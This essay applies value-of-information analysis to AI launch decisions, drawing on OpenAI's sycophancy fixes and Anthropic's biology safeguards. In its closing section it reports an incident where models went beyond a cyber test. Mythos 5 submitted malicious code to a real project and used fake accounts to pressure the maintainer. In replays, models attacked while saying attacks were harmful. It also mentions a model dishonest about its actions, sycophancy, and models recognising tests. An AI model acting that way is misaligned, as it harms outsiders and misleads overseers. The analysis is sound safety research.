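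The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate of a category of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from prompts that had caused earlier models to fail got 7 right. Over all 20 categories for the GPT-5.4 model, though, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. In the worst case, one misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues treat an error of that size as a reason to limit reliance on the method, and a developer can set that limit sensibly only because they recorded the error. Recording human testers' errors in the same way would show developers when to trust the testers.

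### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception or a flawed personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to add an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback. In July 2025 Georgetown Law pointed out that outsiders had no way to confirm the fixes.

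The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Unlike the A/B tests of the April update, these measured sycophancy directly. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the grader.

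An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a real but smaller improvement. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

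The audit also casts doubt on how long any such result stays valid. An August test of GPT-5 through the API, the connection that other software uses, found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API under the same model name and found roughly the reverse. Assumption 6 fails if a company can change a model this much without renaming it.

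OpenAI added tests for this kind of harm. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an October 2025 update and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

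OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for new ChatGPT models, reports that one model did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test, where the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. A trial with real users found no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI launched the model. Unlike the April 2025 trial, this one measured harm, so it deserved much more weight. How much more depends on the trial's size, which the card does not give. If the old model gives one harmful reply in 10,000 and the new model gives two, a sample of 10,000 replies from the new model will still contain at most one harmful reply 41% of the time.

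The next month OpenAI did block a launch over behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. But Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Because OpenAI had these results to act on, the cancellation doesn't show whether it would keep its promise to stop a launch when test results are good and only the testers object.

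## Claude Opus 4: safeguards adopted before the danger was established

In May 2025, a month after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update unchanged despite doubts about it, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, with extra safeguards. Its staff did not know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they decided to add the safeguards without waiting to find out.

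Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 protections were for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could stay at ASL-2 only if it was "sufficiently far away" from that threshold, so serious doubt about that distance was enough to require ASL-3.

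### What the tests found

The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet group, 42% for users of Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model launched alongside Opus 4), and 63% for users of Opus 4.

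| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet alone | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× |
| First long virology task | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 counts against ASL-3; above 0.8 counts for it |
| Second long virology task | 0.635 | 0.72 | Same |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

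Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the danger, which was sensible with so few participants. The upper threshold of 5× made less sense, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic could therefore have used the trial to help clear the model, but not to show by this standard that it was dangerous.

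The other evidence was mixed too. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Everyone in the planning trial also made critical errors. On a virology quiz with images, even the previous model had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%, so the quiz could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

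Anthropic was also unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. Its best estimates of how test scores translate into real-world help came from a probabilistic model.

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that it had decided after its previous launch to give its next top model ASL-3 protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready and to practise running them. The test results therefore had little value for that decision, although clear evidence that the protections were unnecessary might have reversed it. The results were more useful for deciding to leave Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and for concluding that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

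### What the safeguards do

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that separates prohibited uses from permissible ones, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic could keep them narrow because experts had advised that most of the danger lies in help with long projects rather than in single facts.

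Slower monitoring systems examine conversations afterwards. They are more accurate because they don't have to keep up with live traffic, but they can't stop an answer. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often the classifiers miss something or block a harmless request. It also pays outsiders to report weaknesses, which it aims to fix within days to weeks. It can exempt vetted organisations from some blocks. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

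### How Anthropic has treated later models

Further testing did not settle the question. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called biological risk a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

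Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new one. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for CB-1, and to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses for CB-2.

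By June 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, as CB-1. It judged that the model was not CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with much broader biology safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Anthropic was treating that model as CB-1, not CB-2, but still applying the broader safeguards.

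Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that what expert teams produced with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was not CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

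*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra warning levels to guide decisions when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. A developer can also compare the cost of the safeguards with the expected loss without them.

### What an assessment can be worth

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p and would then cause a loss L. A fully effective safeguard costs c whether the model is dangerous or not. Releasing the model unprotected has an expected loss of pL, so if c is less than pL, the company should use the safeguard. A clairvoyant would let it skip the safeguard whenever the model was harmless. The expected cost would fall from c to pc, which gives

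EVPI = c − pc = (1 − p)c

An assessment can therefore save at most the cost of the safeguards, and only if it shows they are unnecessary. With p = 10%, L = $600 million and c = $10 million, as before, it is worth at most $9 million. In the earlier release decision, where the company could only release the model or hold it back, perfect information was worth $60 million.

L does not appear in the formula. The company only needs to know that pL is greater than c, which in this example means a probability of danger above 1.7%. Advisers who put that probability at 2% and 50% would both use the safeguard, and would pay at most 9.8 and 5, respectively, for an assessment. So Anthropic could reasonably act without settling the probability of danger, on which forecasters of biological risk disagree. But the bound covers only the choice of whether to use the safeguard. Expert advice about what to block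 has separate value because it makes the safeguard cheaper or more effective.

### Leaks and blocked biologists

Real safeguards let through some share ℓ of the harm, so they are worth using only when c is less than p(1 − ℓ)L. If ℓ is 30%, p(1 − ℓ)L is 42, so a safeguard with c = 10 is still worth using.

If the company is going to release the model either way, the leak does not change the bound, because the clairvoyant would still save only the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Suppose the company could also hold the model back, at a cost of 100 in lost business. Releasing a dangerous model with leaky safeguards costs 10 + 180 = 190, so the clairvoyant would tell the company to hold it and save 90. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, so this adds 9 to the EVPI and doubles it to 18. Leaks below 15% do not raise the EVPI because releasing the protected model would still cost less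 than holding it.

Safeguards also burden legitimate users. If that burden is b, the bound becomes (1 − p)(c + b), as long as c + b is less than the expected loss the safeguard prevents. With no leak and b = 30, perfect knowledge of the danger is worth 36 instead of 9.

Fable 5 shows how large the burden can be. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocked requests went to a less capable model. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifiers. Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that harmless requests triggered the blocks and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

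In August Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. If the burden of 30 fell by the same proportion, the bound would drop from 36 to about 13. Most of that reduction would come from learning which requests are harmless, even if nobody learned more about whether the model is dangerous. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Patients and researchers bear part of that burden, so a company that counts only its own lost sales will set b too low.

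### Cheaper classifiers

Anthropic described the extra computing needed for Opus 4's classifiers only as "moderate". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) had reported that an earlier research version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a new version of its classifiers added only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) explains that a first check, which uses little compute, screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Part of the system reuses calculations the main model has already made. The new version refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

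If running a model costs $1 billion a year, a 23.7% overhead for the classifiers comes to $237 million, more than the expected loss of $60 million in the example. The company would release the model without them unless an assessment found it dangerous, and a perfect assessment would be worth 0.1 × ($600 million − $237 million), or about $36 million. With a 1% overhead, the classifiers cost $10 million, so the company should use them without waiting for an assessment, which would be worth at most $9 million.

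### Losses with no natural limit

So far the loss has been a single number. The harm from a biological weapon could range from a small outbreak to a pandemic, and the average may depend mostly on the worst cases. Suppose the loss is at least m, and the chance that it exceeds x times m is 1/x. If an analyst caps the loss at K times m, the expected loss in units of m is

1 + ∫₁ᴷ (1/x) dx = 1 + ln K

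The expected loss is 7.9 with a cap of 1,000, 14.8 with a cap of 1,000,000, and infinite with no cap. If the chance of exceeding x fell as 1/x² instead, raising the cap from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would only raise the expected loss from 1.999 to just under 2. The analyst therefore needs to know how quickly the tail shrinks, but the events that would reveal this have hardly ever happened.

An arbitrary cap on losses can then determine whether a safeguard is worth buying. Let m be $10 million, with the same 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If losses are capped at $10 billion, the expected loss is $7.9 million, which is less than the price of a $10 million safeguard. Raising the cap to $10 trillion increases the expected loss to $14.8 million, so the safeguard becomes worth buying. A company with $10 billion to lose might use the lower cap without thinking about it, because any further loss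 would fall on other people. The value of perfect information rises only from $6.9 million to $9 million, because it can never exceed (1 − p)c.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this problem can arise even when the physical process looks well behaved. He asked how much a society should give up today to have one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. In a standard model its value is C^(−η), where C is future consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If y is the logarithm of C and f(y) is its probability density, the expected value is

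∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

For very bad outcomes, y is a large negative number and e^(−ηy) is enormous. If f is a normal distribution with a known spread, the probabilities shrink fast enough to keep the integral finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Under Weitzman's assumptions, this gives f a fatter tail, which shrinks only as a power of y, and the integral becomes infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem. Weitzman got a finite answer by limiting how bad outcomes could get. His "dismal theorem" is that willingness to pay grows without bound as that limit is relaxed.

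William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up almost everything to remove a tiny risk of extinction, but no society behaves that way about asteroids. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn about a danger and change policy before the worst happens.

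Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), added that once the value of an extra unit has a ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Weitzman agreed that nobody should spend without limit, but argued that cost-benefit results can depend heavily on assumptions about the tail that the data cannot settle. Nordhaus's objection rules out unlimited spending, but an analyst still has to decide whether to stop at $10 billion or $10 trillion. She should calculate the budget under both caps and show the decision-maker if the choice between them changes the result.

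### Keeping the choice open

Some losses are also irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. If people will learn more about the land's value later, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit, because they can still develop it then but could not restore it once developed. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

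Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which can't be withdrawn once they are out. Publishing would bring a gain of 100 if the model is harmless and a loss of 600 if it is dangerous, spread evenly over two years. The chance that the model is dangerous is again 10%.

- Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.
- Waiting a year and learning nothing is worth half as much, or 15.
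- Waiting a year and learning the truth is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, because the company then publishes only a harmless model.

A company that ignores what it will learn publishes now, since 30 is more than 15, but one that expects an answer within the year should wait, because waiting is then worth 45. The quasi-option value is 45 − 15 = 30. Michael Hanemann showed in *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989) that it equals the value of the information to someone who has already chosen to wait. If the company could recall the weights after a year, it should publish immediately, because publishing now would be worth 15 in the first year and 45 in the second.

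Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company may remove or adjust Claude Opus 4's safeguards if it finds that the model is below the threshold that requires them. But the company could not take back help the model had already given to someone building a weapon, or weights that a thief had copied. Using the safeguards first therefore kept more choices open than releasing the model without them.

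The argument for waiting is weaker if the information never arrives, as with Anthropic's laboratory trial, or if it comes only from use. A. Myrick Freeman pointed out in *The Quasi-Option Value of Irreversible Development* (1984) that when only development produces the information, quasi-option value can favour developing. By releasing Opus 4 with safeguards, Anthropic could learn from real traffic how many harmless requests its classifiers blocked, which it could not have learned by holding the model back.

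## Forecasters who disagree about catastrophe

In the safeguard example, advisers who put the probability of danger at 2% and at 50% would both have protected the model. Disagreement matters more when a company can only release a model or hold it back, because those two advisers would then choose opposite actions. Neither would pay for the expert panel in the release decision. Howard's formulas need a single prior (assumption 1), but informed people disagree by a factor of 100 or more about the probability of AI's worst dangers.

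### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields. The specialists thought AI was much more likely to cause human extinction this century than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much.

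The institute then organised a longer debate between fewer people, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023 they read, made forecasts and argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

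The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even some of that movement had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result well. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. They disagreed more about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

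Small changes of belief are common in adversarial collaborations, in which researchers work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had done this and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### Which questions would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%. Many of the other questions that mattered to one group hardly mattered to the other. The worried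 group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters to find better questions. They turned the answers into 75 questions about events that might change someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their forecasts. The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty on average, compared with under 0.3% for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. These scores rest on a few people's very quick judgements about events mostly far in the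 future.

Both studies call their score "value of information", but it measures how far a belief is expected to move, not how much a decision improves. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". One forecaster starts at 25% and would move to 6.2% after a yes or 29.7% after a no. Another starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Suppose these were forecasts of the flaw in the release decision, where the company should hold the model if the probability is above one in seven (14.3%). The first forecaster would hold by default but release after a yes, so the answer is worth $11.3 million to her. The second would release either way, so the answer is worth nothing to her, even though a yes would more than triple her forecast.

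Some disagreements about the probability of catastrophe matter less for policy than they seem to. One sceptic in the study said "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

### Forecasts that time has tested

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, but some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In a 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it by the time the study came out. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk was therefore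 already 1.5%, and a company using 0.3% as its prior would have been too low by a factor of five. The experts may still have been right about how much such a model would raise the risk.

The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that specialists and superforecasters had both badly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This is a good reason to distrust low forecasts that depend on AI progressing slowly. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a forecaster who misjudges how soon AI will pass a test may still be right about what happens afterwards.

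### One panel under different priors

The panel in the release decision was worth $24 million at a prior of 10%. With the same payoffs and error rates, its value at any prior p is

- 440p − 20 for p between 4.5% and 14.3%, where the company would otherwise release and a flag stops it
- 80 − 260p for p between 14.3% and 30.8%, where the company would otherwise hold and a clean report lets it release
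- zero for any other p

| Prior chance of a flaw | Best action without the panel | Panel's value ($ million) | Value of perfect information ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 | 6 |
| 5% | Release | 2 | 30 |
| 10% | Release | 24 | 60 |
| 14.3% | Either | 42.9 | 85.7 |
| 20.5% | Hold | 26.7 | 79.5 |
| 30% | Hold | 2 | 70 |
| 40% | Hold | 0 | 60 |

A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% would release the model even if the panel flagged it, because a flag would raise her estimate only to 3.4%. One who puts it at 40% would hold the model even after a clean report, which would lower his estimate only to 20%. Neither would pay for the panel, because its report would not change either decision. But at 20.5%, the average of their forecasts, the panel is worth $26.7 million.

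### Is the average a legitimate prior?

Suppose a third person, a manager with no view of her own, thinks each forecaster is equally likely to have the right probability. Her probability of a flaw is then 20.5%, and the panel is worth $26.7 million to her. She would hold the model without the panel, but release it if the panel's report were clean.

The average is much less useful if the two forecasters have to agree on the decision. They would disagree about the release both before and after the review, whatever the panel reported. A flag would widen the gap between their probabilities of a flaw from 39 percentage points to 67. Both accept the panel's error rates, so a flag multiplies each forecaster's odds of a flaw by 3.5, and one's odds remain 66 times the other's.

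The result also depends on how the manager averages the forecasts. If she takes the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds instead of the mean of their probabilities, she gets a prior of 7.6%. She would then release the model if no panel were available, and the panel would be worth $13.4 million. Averaging the probabilities leads to a different decision without a panel, and the two methods' values for the panel differ by a factor of two.

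The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians must assign the same probability to an event if they start with identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities for that event. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The forecasters in the 2023 debate started from very different views of how the world usually changes, so the theorem gives them little reason to move toward each other's estimates.

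Iskandar (2026) sensibly argues in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that if an analyst can defend the weights she gives to different views, she should average those views and use the ordinary formulas. If she can't, she should keep the whole set of priors, because the average would hide how little the evidence settles.

### Working with a set of priors

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than randomness. It illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side, where each of three other sides may have one too. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and the player doesn't know enough to narrow that range.

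An analyst can calculate the value of information for every prior in such a range. Iskandar does this for a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy, using 12 combinations of evidence and the mixtures between them. Perfect information is worth £329 per patient under one standard set of assumptions, but the value ranges from £84 to £514 across the whole set. If research must be worth at least £50 per patient, it qualifies under every prior, whereas a minimum of £800 rules it out under all of them. With a minimum of £250, the decision depends on which prior is chosen, and the evidence doesn't settle that choice.

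The value of information is at most £349 under any of the 12 combinations, but it reaches £514 under a mixture of two of them, where the treatment and standard care are equally good. The panel's value also peaks where releasing and holding are equally good. In another of Iskandar's examples, information is worth nothing under both extreme priors but 5/14 of a unit between them. Asking only the most and least worried advisers what a review is worth can therefore miss all of its value. If nobody is willing to treat the priors in between as reasonable, though, the higher figure doesn't justify spending more.

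The company still can't decide what to do from a range of values alone. One common rule is to pick the plan with the best expected result under its least favourable prior. With priors from 1% to 40%, releasing the model has an expected loss of up to $180 million, so the company holds it. Following the panel's advice has an expected loss of up to $24 million, which is also worse than holding the model, so the panel is worth nothing. The company acts as the forecaster at 40% would, and the other forecaster's estimate doesn't affect the decision. If the highest prior were 25%, following the panel would have an expected gain of at least $15 million under every prior in the range, and the company should be willing to pay up to that amount for the panel.

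### How free information can do harm

Good's theorem guarantees that free information does no harm on average when the company has a single prior. If the company uses a set of priors and the worst-case rule, the guarantee depends on whether it may ignore what it learns. Iskandar proves that the value of the information cannot fall below zero if the company can choose a plan that takes the same action whatever the signal.

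His counterexample offers a choice between doing nothing, which yields zero, and an action that gains 1 if a signal matches a hidden state and loses 1 if it doesn't. Under one prior the signal always matches, and under the other it never does. Someone who sees no signal does nothing. If the rules instead require her to act after one signal and do nothing after the other, and each signal comes up half the time, then under the worse prior she loses 1 half the time, so the information has a value of −1/2. A company could get into this position if it promised a regulator, before anyone knew what the test measured, that it would release after a pass and hold after a fail.

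Being free to ignore the signal isn't always enough, because the company may no longer want to ignore it after seeing it. Suppose everyone agrees that 10% of models like this one have the flaw, so releasing is worth $30 million. A new test fails half of all models, but nobody knows how failing relates to the flaw. The flawed models might all fail, all pass, or split in any proportion. After either result, the probability of a flaw could therefore be anywhere from zero to 20%.

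Either result turns the precise 10% into a wide range, an effect statisticians call dilation. At 20%, releasing the model has an expected loss of $40 million, so a company that decides by the worst case will hold the model after either result and give up the $30 million. If it foresees this, it should pay almost $30 million to avoid a free test. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined such cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), and Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that people with sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information.

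Before seeing the result, the company could commit to release and so avoid the loss. That would fit Iskandar's theorem, which compares whole plans chosen in advance. The company could also use a more permissive rule that allows any action that is best under at least one prior. Both releasing and holding would then be acceptable after the test, so the company would not have to change its mind. Bradley and Steele prefer rules like this, which may permit a person to avoid free evidence but never require them to.

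It seems wrong to blame the test for the loss. Under the worst-case rule, the test counts as bad news whatever it shows, which is a good reason not to apply the rule automatically after every result. A developer can prevent much of the problem by first trying a new test on models whose flaws it already knows. Even rough estimates of the test's detection and false-alarm rates would narrow the range.

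### Outcomes nobody has listed

A set of priors still requires a list of what might happen. Suppose the model also has a 5% chance of a second, independent flaw that nobody has thought of, and that releasing a model with either flaw or both would cost the company $600 million. The true chance of a disaster is 14.5%, just above the threshold, so the company should hold the model. But the company still calculates 10% and releases it. It would also put no value on a search for the second flaw, because it never gave that flaw a probability that the search could change.

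True unawareness is a more extreme problem than OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had written rules against it, but did not include it in the launch tests. If OpenAI had been truly unaware of sycophancy, no one could have asked for a test of it.

*The Value of Information and the Value of Awareness* (2016), by the economist John Quiggin, treats awareness as having its own value. Spyros Galanis showed in *The Value of Information under Unawareness* (2015) that more information can leave a person worse off if unawareness leads her to misread it. For example, if a fault blocks users' complaints, staff who don't know this can happen may take the drop in complaints as proof that the model is safe.

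A developer can estimate how often it fails to anticipate serious harms by keeping dated lists of the harms it expects and later counting how many serious incidents were missing from them. If three of the last ten were missing, it has some reason to set aside part of the budget for open-ended review and for reading users' complaints. The count doesn't predict how bad the next surprise will be, so how much to set aside remains a judgement.

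### Buying a check without settling the prior

For dangers that are on the list, a company often doesn't need its advisers to agree on a prior. It can calculate the priors at which a check's value equals its price, then ask where each adviser's own prior falls relative to them. If the panel costs $5 million, it is worth buying for any prior from 5.7% to 28.8%. Advisers with priors of 8% and 25% would both buy it, and both would value it at about $15 million before the fee. The first would want it because it might stop a bad release, and the second because it might allow a good one.

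The same calculation shows which checks would be useful to someone outside the range. The forecaster at 1% needs a flag that is at least 16.5 times as likely from a flawed model as from a sound one. If the detection rate is 70%, the false-alarm rate must therefore be below about 4%. The forecaster at 40% needs a clean report he can trust, which requires a detection rate above 80% if the false-alarm rate is 20%. Sceptics should therefore seek solid demonstrations of danger, while worried people should seek searches that rarely miss anything. The sceptics in the 2023 debate likewise said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

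A break-even prior doesn't help when some advisers put the probability of catastrophe above it and others put it below. The company then has to decide whose forecast deserves more weight. Using a break-even prior also requires everyone to accept the check's error rates.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studied expert judgement on nuclear and other risks, developed a way to set the weights from evidence. The analyst asks experts for ranges for the quantities she needs and for others whose true values she already knows or will soon learn. She scores the experts on how often the truth falls inside their ranges and on how narrow the ranges are. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time gets little or no weight, regardless of seniority.

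For rare catastrophes, it is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. Rosenberg and colleagues report that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction, so scores on short-term questions would do little to distinguish them. The biological risk study adds a complication, since experts can be badly wrong about the pace of AI and still know a great deal about epidemics. An analyst should score them separately on each subject.

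Rough weights are often enough to tell whether the panel is worth anything. If the company averages the forecasts of 1% and 40%, the panel has some value as long as the 40% forecast gets between 9% and 76% of the weight. The choice of what to do without the panel depends more closely on the weights, because the company should release if the 40% forecast gets less than 34% of the weight and hold if it gets more.

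## Safety tests that a model can recognise

Every adviser who estimated the expert panel's value assumed a 70% detection rate, whether she put the chance of a flaw at 1% or at 40%. Under assumption 2, the decision-maker knows this rate and checking does not change it. But some flawed models may behave better when they recognise a test, and the panel's true detection rate for those models could be far below 70%.

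Some of the best evidence on this comes from a test that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated network. It left their internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to find out the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, and in 10 of them a model went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces those 17 to nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

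Before the release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" in its behaviour to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### What the replays found

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise, so it might have misunderstood the situation. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the progress summary the model was working from to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

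With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. Reviewers who had only interviewed the model would have been reassured. Several other models also attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm, although the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

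They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
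| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
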